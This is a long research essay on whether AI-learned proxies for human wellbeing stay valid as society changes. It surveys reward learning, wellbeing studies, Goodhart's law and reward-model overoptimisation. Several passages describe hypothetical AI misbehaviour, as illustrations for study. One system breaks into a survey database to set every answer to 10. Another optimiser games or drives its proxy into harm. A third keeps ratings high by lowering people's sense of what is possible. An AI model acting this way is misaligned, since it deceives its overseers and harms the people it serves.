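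Work and money raise the same problem. Someone may take an extra shift because she enjoys the work or because she needs the pay. A reward function learned from her choices could treat the shift, or the money, as good in itself, and it would predict her behaviour well as long as she needed the pay. In the machine-run society, where everyone has a comfortable income, it would still count the shift as a benefit.

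Marklund and colleagues separate the reward of a state from its value. Reward is how good the state is in itself. Value also counts the rewards likely to follow, measured against the long-run average. Their formal example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with small probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or go on to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state.

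For example, let the common state be an ordinary day, the instrumental goal a day of unpleasant overtime, and the terminal goal a family reunion that the overtime pays for. Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. Someone who always moves on then spends an average of 98 ordinary days, one day of overtime and one day at the reunion in each cycle. Her average reward is (−1 + 100)/100 = 0.99 a day. If she stayed in overtime forever, her average reward would be −1 a day, the worst possible.

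Now suppose the learned proxy mixes reward with value:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

β is the degree to which means are confused with ends, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table sets the value of an ordinary day at 0, a choice that doesn't affect any decision.

| β | Overtime | Reunion | Average proxy score if she always moves on | Average proxy score if she stays in overtime |
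|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.99 | −1 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.02 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 97.02 | 99.01 | 1.96 | 97.02 |

With β at only 0.03, the reunion's proxy score is still about fifty times higher than overtime's. But the reunion happens once in a hundred days and overtime is available every day, so an agent that maximises the proxy would keep her in overtime permanently. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed amount of confusion, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough.

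They also show how a standard training method can produce the confusion. The method asks people to choose between short stretches of behaviour and assumes they add up only the rewards they can see. If people also consider what will happen next, and each comparison covers a single step from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the method learns value instead of reward. The bottom row of the table shows this case, where overtime looks almost as good as the reunion. With longer stretches, the method would learn a mixture of value and reward.

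The proof covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a merely useful state is easy to stay in. An earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge fits this description. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but its learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

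A more accurate model of how people choose should reduce such errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small mistake in that model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, but only through contrived patterns of behaviour. But under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfied in their tests, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in that model. Their experiments, including one using human play in Lunar Lander, supported this result.

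However, Hong and colleagues assumed that the data determine a unique reward function, so they did not address partial identifiability. Their bound also applies only to the error in the reward, not to how well an agent using that reward will behave. In the overtime example, a small error in the reward was enough to turn the best policy into the worst.

### Do simplicity and pretraining narrow the choice?

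A defender of learned proxies can reply that most functions that fit the data are absurd and no sensible learner would choose them. People learn what others want from limited data. A language model's vast training text also describes retirees, heirs, monks and volunteers, for whom work and a sense of purpose often do not go together. Pretraining may therefore supply the cases that the survey lacked, and a general tendency towards simple functions could rule out the absurd ones that remain.

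Skalse and Abate describe three conditions under which favoring simple functions will probably lead to a learned reward function close to the true one. First, it must be likely that the true reward function is simple, in some stated sense. Second, the learner must choose a function that is simple in the same sense whenever one fits the data. Third, the simple functions that fit the data must be close to one another in the respects that matter for the new use. The third condition fails in the work-and-purpose example, because "only work matters" and "only purpose matters" are equally simple but give the new resident opposite scores.

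Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a deeper difficulty for a learner that has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. If she works overtime to pay for a reunion, she may want the reunion and plan sensibly, but she may also want the exact opposite and reliably act against her own wishes. Reversing both the wants and the planning adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so simplicity hardly favours either account. Some useless accounts are simpler than the sensible one, such as the claim that whatever she does is exactly what she wants.

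The argument is partly informal, because which description is shortest depends on the language used to write it, just as the resident's score depended on the survey's units. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the argument holds for any reasonable language. They conclude that a learner needs some normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and they cannot be learned from observation alone.

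Pretraining may supply some of these assumptions. People write about their regrets, their bad habits and the reasons for their choices, and a model that treats most of these accounts as accurate can rule out the idea that everyone acts against their own wishes. Treating them as accurate is itself an assumption, though few people would reject it. Pretraining cannot supply evidence from a society that has never existed. Novels and essays about life without work record the expectations of people who lived in societies built around jobs.

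To answer the problem fully, the defender would need to show that, among functions that fit the past equally well, pretrained models tend to learn ones that also predict new cases well. Testing this requires cases where two things that used to go together have separated and researchers have good independent evidence of how people fared. For example, researchers could train a model only on records from before a major social change and compare its forecasts with what happened to people afterwards. Success across many such changes would be evidence that the model's inductive bias is suited to predicting human wellbeing. To apply that evidence to the machine-run society, the defender would still have to assume that the loss of work resembles the changes in the test.

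## Do the causes and self-reports of wellbeing stay stable when lives change?

Nobody has surveyed a society without work, but researchers have followed people through other large changes, including unemployed people who became pensioners and countries that grew several times richer or went to war. The patterns in the earlier data held up well in some cases, but in others a model fitted to them would have got even the direction of change wrong.

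### Unemployed people who reach retirement age

When a long-term unemployed person retires, her income and daily routine stay much the same, but nobody expects her to look for work any more. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses this change to study how much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking the expectation to work, a question that cannot be answered with the jobs model.

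Their data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people every year. Between 1984 and 2009, they followed about 2,800 people into retirement, including 696 who had been unemployed for at least two years. Everyone in the sample was at least 50 and said they did not intend to work again. Participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

| | Last interview before retirement | First interview after retirement |
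|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

Few events move this scale by much. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) reports a gain for the unemployed of around 0.3 points in a later version of the study, about twice what newlyweds experience.

The gain differed between men and women. Hetschko and colleagues controlled for health, income and other circumstances. Among people with no earlier long spell of unemployment, men who retired from unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. For women, the difference was only 0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, unemployed women who had also been out of work earlier in life became 0.36 points more satisfied when they retired. In a presentation of their robustness checks, Hetschko and colleagues report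 a larger gain for people whose retirement was outside their control, which makes it more likely that retirement caused the gain.

Their explanation uses a theory from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people get satisfaction from goods, leisure and meeting the norms of their social category. The norm for people of working age is to have a job. An unemployed person breaks that norm until she retires, when it stops applying to her.

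The 2011 paper holds the broken norm "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of wellbeing. In a VoxEU article, the same researchers say only that it seems to account for most of the loss. This weaker claim fits their evidence better, because retirement also ends job hunting and the fear of future unemployment. People who had been looking for work gained about 0.43 points more than those who had not, although this estimate is imprecise. An earlier study by Knabe and another economist had found that fear of future unemployment is the reason past unemployment keeps hurting people.

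The data also show how easily a model could overstate the effect of unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues looked separately at 258 people who still had a job three years before retirement and then lost it. While they were still employed, their satisfaction already averaged 6.31, compared with 7.29 for people who went on to retire from their jobs. Their average slipped to 6.25 in unemployment and rose to 6.61 in retirement. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore existed before the job loss. When the researchers compared the same people over time, this last spell of unemployment lowered satisfaction by 0.29 points for men and 0.25 for women. A proxy fitted to a single survey could attribute the whole difference of about one point to unemployment.

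A proxy's score also depends on which measure of wellbeing it was trained on. In a 2010 study that Hetschko and colleagues review, long-term unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but reported about the same balance of positive and negative emotions over a day. They felt sadder during similar activities but spent more of the day on activities they enjoyed. A proxy trained on daily emotions would give our jobless forty-year-old roughly the same score as her employed twin, even today.

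The retirement result suggests that concept shift could happen in the machine-run society, because having no job goes with a higher rating once people are no longer expected to work. Regional studies also suggest this. In Britain, the wellbeing gap between people with and without jobs narrows when regional unemployment rises. In Switzerland, the gap is smaller where voters gave less support to cutting unemployment benefits. But most people of working age still had jobs in all these places, so the studies give no direct evidence about a society where 90% do not.

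People who retired from jobs lost a daily routine and regular contact with colleagues, yet their average rating stayed at 7.2. This suggests that many people can replace what work gave them, although 31% of these retirees became less satisfied and a similar share became more satisfied. They also had pensions and had accepted that their working lives were over.

Retirees are still an imperfect guide to someone who has never needed a job. Only 38% of those who retired from unemployment had spent a year or more out of work before their last spell, so most had probably worked for decades. They also moved into a role that other people recognised. But in a society that has just automated its work, people might still expect a healthy forty-year-old to have a job.

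### Income and the Easterlin dispute

Economists usually describe the relationship between income and life satisfaction with a logarithm:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Here a sets the starting level and b the slope. Under this formula, equal proportional increases in income have equal effects, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year raises satisfaction as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimated the slope with Gallup World Poll data collected in more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. In a simple comparison across countries, b was about 0.6, so a country with twice the income per head scores about 0.42 points higher.

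In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin found that countries often do not become happier as they grow richer, which is puzzling if richer countries are happier. Economists have argued about this paradox ever since. In the latest defence of Easterlin's finding, *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) reviews evidence from up to 123 countries and concludes that long-run growth in income has no meaningful relationship with long-run growth in happiness.

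In Nigeria, one of his examples, income per head was below $1,000 in 1990 and had more than quintupled by 2012. A slope of 0.6 would predict a rise of about one point in life satisfaction, but average satisfaction fell. India's satisfaction stagnated during rapid growth, while Brazil's rose only modestly as its income more than doubled. Russia and South Africa did become happier as they grew, but Russia was recovering from the collapse of communism and South Africa had ended apartheid.

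Critics read the international data differently. Reason's *More Money Does Buy More Happiness* describes a 2012 analysis in which Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers found that economic growth raises happiness over time and saw no income level at which the effect stops. O'Connor replies that much of the contrary evidence reflects short-run swings. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series can show income and happiness rising together without any lasting gain in happiness. He also excludes 13 formerly communist countries because their data begin after the collapse and cover only the recovery.

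One of O'Connor's figures supports the critics more than he suggests. According to the largest estimate from his work with Easterlin, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over a century, that extra growth multiplies income by only about 2.7, which is one unit on the natural logarithmic scale, so the estimate implies a steeper slope than the 0.6 from comparing countries. The case for the paradox therefore depends on their other estimates, which are smaller, and on their finding no statistically significant relationship for developed or less-developed countries. Those non-significant results are compatible with no effect, but if the uncertainty is wide, they may also be compatible with a slope of 0.6.

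Oparina, Clark and Layard take a middle position. Once they account for factors such as health and social support, income has no significant effect on wellbeing in rich countries, whether they compare countries or follow them over time. In poor countries, income raises wellbeing in both comparisons. The Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* makes the same distinction between rich and poor countries. O'Connor disagrees about poor countries. He sees no stronger long-run relationship there, and would probably consider ten years of data too short to settle the question.

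Now suppose automation makes everyone a hundred times richer. With b at 0.6, satisfaction should rise by 0.6 × ln(100), or about 2.76 points.

| Average today | Forecast with a slope of 0.6 | Forecast if more income has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 8 |

The formula fails in the last row because it predicts a score above 10, the top of the ladder. The other two rows give possible scores, but they depend on assumptions that today's data cannot check for rich countries. A poor country could grow for a while and stay within the range of national incomes already observed, but a rich country going from $50,000 to $5 million per head would end up far outside it.

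Even if the curve kept its shape, comparing countries may not show what happens to wellbeing when everyone's income rises at once. Easterlin's explanation is that people with more money are happier partly because others have less. If everyone's income rose a hundredfold, nobody would gain relative to anyone else. Rich countries also tend to have better health and stronger institutions, and a formula fitted to data from different countries counts the effects of these advantages as effects of income, whether or not more money would bring them.

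### Proxies that decide who gets aid

Governments in low- and middle-income countries often lack reliable records of who is poor. Many use a proxy means test, a model that estimates a household's consumption from things an official can easily record, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and the number of children. Researchers measure consumption in a sample of perhaps 5,000 to 20,000 households and fit the model to those data. Officials then record the same characteristics for every household in a registry, and households whose estimated consumption is below a threshold qualify for aid. At least fifty countries target benefits this way, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

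Consumption is much narrower than wellbeing, but later surveys measure it again, so researchers can see how quickly a learned proxy for it goes out of date. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock did this with 25 rounds of survey data from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda, collected between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on one round and compared the estimates with consumption in later rounds, always using households outside the training data.

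Even with an up-to-date test, about 37% of the households selected for a programme meant for the poorest 30% were not in that group, and the same share of the poorest households missed out. Aiken and colleagues found that this error rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update, with increases ranging from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda. Governments usually wait five to eight years between updates, so after five years the error rate would be about 8.5 points higher. More complex machine learning models deteriorated at a similar rate.

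Most of this loss came from old descriptions of the households. An out-of-date registry, which might still list a roof the family has since replaced, added about 1.85 points of error a year, while an out-of-date model added only 0.65. The two effects partly offset each other when both are old, so the combined loss was 1.7 points rather than 2.5. In ordinary times, then, what the model had learned about assets and consumption remained fairly useful, and officials could recover much of the accuracy by visiting the households again. Studies in Bolivia and Sri Lanka, each covering one to three years, found little deterioration of either kind.

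Community rankings of poverty also become less accurate with time, though perhaps more slowly than a model's predictions. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso that compared such rankings with a proxy means test. The test was more accurate at first, but within a year the rankings were more accurate, partly because communities gave more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

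Differences between places can matter as much as changes over time. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, predicted the wealth of 856 survey respondents in Rwanda and 1,234 in Afghanistan from their mobile phone use. The method worked when he fitted a separate model in each country, but a model trained in one could not estimate wealth in the other.

Sudden shocks do more damage. Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026), in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, fitted models to one national survey and used them to estimate poverty in a later one. Some models used only slow-moving features, such as housing and education. Others also had fast-moving ones, such as whether the family had eaten meat in the past week. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* gives the results:

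| | Poverty before | Poverty after | Estimate from slow features | Linear estimate with fast features added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, COVID-19 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34–43% | 53.3% |

A family that loses its income in a lockdown still has the same roof, so a model that estimates wellbeing from roofs will give the same estimate as before. Adding what the family ate last week as an input turns much of this concept shift (a change in how the inputs relate to wellbeing) into covariate shift (a change in the inputs themselves). Random forests and neural networks did not solve the problem without that information.

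In Rwanda, where the economy grew between 2005/6 and 2010/11, the same models all estimated poverty accurately from slow-changing features alone, because housing and other assets improved along with incomes. This suggests that the accuracy of a learned proxy depends less on how large a change is than on whether the recorded features change along with people's lives.

However, Yoshida and colleagues show that fast-moving features restore accuracy only if their relationship with welfare stays stable. Buying meat is a good signal of prosperity in a country where people buy more of it as they get richer, but it would become a poor one if a new religious movement or a cheap substitute led prosperous families to give meat up. Economists who study lockdowns know roughly which purchases a poor family cuts first, but nobody has comparable experience of a society without work.

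Good results on old data may not help a team choose between its own models. *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a World Bank contest in which participants got feedback on their models from surveys taken between 2015 and 2018. The organisers then scored the final entries on data from 2022. Models with standard features often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Nearly half the participants failed to submit the best model they had built, and of those who could have finished in the top ten, only one did. The organisers did not tell participants which country the data came from, which made the task harder than it would be for a real ministry.

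### Chatbots and loneliness

Some changes create situations that earlier surveys could not have included. Until recently, someone who spent an hour a day talking about her worries was almost certainly talking to another person. If a proxy learned from data collected then that conversation protects people from loneliness, it might score an hour with a chatbot the same as an hour with a person.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had, and looked for effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic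 use.

The assigned conditions made no significant overall difference. But participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, and those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published a companion study at the same time, an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions.

The researchers did not assign heavy use at random, so the link with it may exist because lonely people turned to the chatbot more often. According to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang was wary of people concluding that more use will necessarily have harmful effects. Neither study had gone through peer review when it came out.

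The null result is also limited because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. The trial compared different kinds of use, so it could not show whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot. It also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for a friendship to fade or a habit to form. The trial gives a proxy's designers no good reason to count chatbot conversation as ordinary social contact, but it does not show that they should count it as a harm. They would need a separate feature for it, and long-term data on people who had and had not been given access to a chatbot.

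### When a rating stays at 7

All the survey evidence above, apart from the aid data, relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by their ratings from year to year. There are two well-known reasons why a rating might stay flat while circumstances improve.

*Adaptation* is a change in how satisfied people are. Someone gets a larger house, enjoys it for a while, then gets used to it and is about as satisfied as before. Her satisfaction rating returns to 7, which accurately reflects how satisfied she is.

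*Rescaling* is a change in how people use the numbers on a rating scale. A common survey question asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom. If the best life someone can imagine improves, she needs to be more satisfied than before to choose the same step. Rescaling is one form of what health researchers call *response shift*, a change in what people mean by their own ratings. Another form is a change in priorities. After an illness, for instance, a patient may judge her life mainly by her family and hardly at all by her fitness.

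Here is rescaling with invented numbers. Suppose we could measure a woman's satisfaction on a fixed scale, with the worst possible life always at 0, and suppose she divides the range up to the best possible life into equal steps:

rating = 10 × satisfaction / best possible life

| | Satisfaction | Best life she thinks possible | Her rating | Her rating, on today's scale, of her life in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
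| 1990 | 7 | 10 | 7 | – |
| 2020, after decades of progress | 9.8 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 2020, after a disaster instead | 5.6 | 8 | 7 | 8.75 |

She answers 7 each time, although her satisfaction has risen by 40% in one case and fallen by 20% in the other. A proxy trained to predict ratings would score all three lives the same.

The last column shows how researchers try to detect the change. They ask people today to rate their lives in the past, a technique health researchers call the then-test, and compare the answers with what people said at the time. In the second row, she said 7 in 1990 but now gives that same life a 5. If her memory is good, the difference suggests her scale has stretched.

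Adaptation can also explain the 5. When she thinks back to 1990, she may judge her small flat by what she is used to now, forgetting that she was content there. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, acknowledge that no study has definitively separated the two explanations, and they see no reason why both could not be true.

In their own work, they assume rescaling and work out what would follow. They took American life-satisfaction data from 1959 to 2008 and corrected for changes in the scale using people's ratings of their past lives, with an allowance for errors of memory. The corrected series rises substantially and, depending on the kind of rescaling they assume, runs more or less parallel to income per head. On this reading, the Easterlin paradox disappears for the United States because Americans became more satisfied while also rating their lives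 more strictly.

Their case is most persuasive on disasters. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was about the same in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion, as in 2018. Ratings around the world also stayed surprisingly flat in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown. People may have adapted to both within a year or two, but it seems at least as likely that many lowered their idea of the best life available, as in the bottom row of the table. The corrected data do show a fall in life satisfaction in both cases. Prati and Senik also found that most respondents, when asked directly, thought their own understanding of 0 and 10 had changed over time.

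Migration raises a similar puzzle without a disaster. New Zealand chooses among some applicants for residence by lottery, so researchers could compare winners with losers. Those who moved had much higher real incomes and rated their position higher than before, yet their wellbeing ratings were no higher. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, but adaptation would produce the same ratings here too.

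There is also evidence that ratings keep much of their meaning over time. They fall in recessions and recover afterwards. They fell in Russia and apparently in Hungary when communism collapsed, so people do not always adjust their scale in a way that hides a national crisis. O'Connor points out that long-run happiness has risen in some countries and fallen in others, which would be odd if ratings always returned to the same level. Within a single survey, several experiments suggest that people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal, so that going from 3 to 4 means about as much as going from 7 to 8.

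A team training a proxy on decades of ratings would have to take a side in this dispute. If adaptation explains the flat trend, the ratings are accurate and material progress has done little for satisfaction in rich countries. If rescaling explains it, a model fitted to uncorrected ratings would learn to undervalue nearly every improvement that reaches everyone at once. It would also score an AI system highly for keeping ratings high by lowering people's idea of what is possible.

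The choice of measure matters less for comparing individual lives. In several panel datasets, Prati and Senik estimated how life events relate to satisfaction, with both the ordinary ratings and their corrected measure. The events explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in satisfaction after the correction, but only the birth of a child changed the direction of its association, which became positive. If they are right, a proxy trained on ordinary ratings would correctly identify whether most events make people's lives better or worse, but would get the direction wrong for the birth of a child.

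## What happens when an AI system optimises a wellbeing proxy?

The unemployed people retired and the countries grew richer for reasons that had nothing to do with a proxy. But an AI system that optimises a proxy chooses between possible futures, so it can itself cause the change that makes the proxy wrong.

Suppose a system compares a million plans for running a town. Most resemble things towns have already tried, and the proxy's scores for these are accurate to within half a point. A few thousand resemble nothing in the training data. Functions that fit the past equally well can give such plans different scores, so the proxy's scores for them may be several points too high or too low. If the town council picks a plan and asks for a forecast, the plan will probably be a familiar one. If the system picks the plan with the highest score, it will probably choose an unfamiliar one whose score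 is much too high. Larger errors where the proxy has no data are enough to cause this, even if it doesn't favour unfamiliar plans on average.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe a slower process called performativity, in which a model changes the data it learns from. A recommendation system, for example, gradually changes how its users behave. Similarly, if a system following the jobs model kept nearly everyone employed, later surveys would include hardly any contented people without jobs, and a proxy retrained on them would have even less evidence that such lives are possible. Maier and colleagues consider research on performativity too preliminary to include in their main argument.

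### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose towns have an average wellbeing of 7, real differences between them have a variance of 0.75, and luck in the interviews adds a variance of 0.25. If both are normally distributed, a town that scores 9 has an expected wellbeing of

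7 + (9 − 7) × 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 8.5

A system that copies this town's policies will gain less than the score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected wellbeing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a designer who knows the variances can correct every score in this way.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves people outside the range where the proxy tracked wellbeing. Among people who sleep between five and eight hours a night, satisfaction might rise with each extra hour. A proxy that extends this line would score people who sleep all day highest. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

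*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. People who own pianos may be more satisfied because a good income pays for the piano and for much else. A system that used piano ownership as its proxy could raise the score by delivering a piano to every home, without giving people the income or the other things it buys.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure. If a government paid care homes according to the wellbeing scores a model assigned to residents' letters, some homes would coach residents on what to write.

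### Wireheading

Wireheading originally meant stimulating pleasure directly, for instance through a wire in the brain. If a proxy scores lives by how pleasant they feel, a powerful system might raise the score more by stimulating everyone's brain than by improving anything else in their lives. Nobody in the surveys lived like this, so the data could not show whether such a life is as good as its score.

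People who disagree about wellbeing will disagree about whether the proxy has failed. A hedonist should accept the high score if the pleasure is real and lasting. A desire theorist would say wireheading is bad for someone who wanted to raise children or build furniture, unless the stimulation changes her desires too. An objective list theorist would say she had lost friendship, knowledge and achievement, however she felt.

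AI researchers also use the word for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal, and *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, uses it in this sense. A system whose reward is the average survey answer could break into the database and change every answer to 10. Nobody's life would change, so the higher score would be worthless on all three accounts of wellbeing.

### Low average error can hide high regret

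Developers often judge a proxy by its average error on test cases. For a system that acts on the scores, a more important measure is *regret*, which is the wellbeing the best available plan would have produced minus the wellbeing the chosen plan produces.

An AI system might use a proxy to choose among a million plans whose true wellbeing ranges from 0 to 8. Suppose the proxy scores every plan perfectly except one, which it scores 9 although that plan would reduce wellbeing to 0. The average error is 9 divided by a million, or 0.000009 points, which would look excellent in a test. But the system chooses the bad plan because it has the highest score. The regret, meaning the wellbeing lost by not choosing the best plan, is 8, the largest possible.

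How wrong a score can be depends on how often the plan appears in the data. If the average error is ε and plan x makes up a share p(x) of the cases, then

error on x ≤ ε / p(x)

If the average error is 0.01 points, the error for a plan that makes up a tenth of the cases can be at most 0.1 points. For a plan that makes up a thousandth, it can be as high as 10 points, and for a plan that never appears, the average sets no limit. If every available plan made up at least a share p of the cases, regret could not exceed ε/p, where ε is the average error, so a low enough average error would be safe. But a system that can invent plans will have some options that don't appear in the data.

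The size of the rare errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than equally huge real benefits. Among the highest scores, a higher score then tends to mean *less* of the goal, and the correction for noise described above no longer works.

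Nobody knows which case applies to a wellbeing proxy in unfamiliar conditions. One model in the ETHICS study gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher score than a severe car accident, so very large errors do occur.

### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also do harm when it measures some goods perfectly and ignores the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation.

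- A state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lower bound. True utility rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so at some point an attribute can only increase if another decreases.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it counts, but it leaves out at least one.
- A robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Suppose a community divides 9 units of resources between comfort, health and friendship. Its true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts comfort and health but not friendship.

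| Comfort | Health | Friendship | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

In the first three rows, the proxy is a good guide, because comfort and health are scarce and friendship is plentiful. After (3, 3, 3), the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, which is overoptimisation. Giving up the last unit of friendship lowers utility by 1 point, while the gains in comfort and health raise it by only 0.24.

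Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum in that state. If some friendship remained, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase comfort, which would raise the proxy further.

Their main theorem shows that true utility can fall below any given level if two conditions hold. The first, compactness, means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition is that some uncounted attribute has a low enough lower bound. The friendship example doesn't illustrate this theorem, because friendship cannot fall below 0 and true utility stops falling at 4.24.

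Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies do harm. To show that it is too weak, he gives an example that satisfies compactness. True utility is happiness x plus beauty y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Neither x nor y can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Optimisation that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. People end up slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

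Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. An optimiser can obviously do harm even if there is such a limit. Neth prefers two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

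The friendship example meets both conditions at (3, 3, 3), because no division without friendship can give a utility above 4.24. But a community that starts at (0, 0, 9), with friends and nothing else, has a utility of 3, so it gains from the same optimisation. It still meets Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance.

The harm therefore depends on how people live before the optimisation starts. For a starving population, a system that counts only food and medicine might be an improvement even at its most extreme. Actual Balance seems more likely to hold in the machine-run society, where people are already comfortable and have other things to lose. Automation would not remove the resource limit, because people who spend more time on whatever the proxy counts would still have less time for friends.

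The model describes learned proxies less accurately. Its proofs require a score that rises with every attribute it counts, but a neural network's score might rise with some attributes and fall with others, or switch between rising and falling as a single attribute increases. Neth also notes that the results describe the long run, so they don't predict how soon harm would begin. They assume that the optimiser causes every change in the world, but an optimiser with less control might be unable to drive any attribute to its minimum.

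### Overoptimisation in reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

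They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the model's answers from their starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

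best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The following table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
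|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With these coefficients, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, but all the improvement is lost only when choosing from about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

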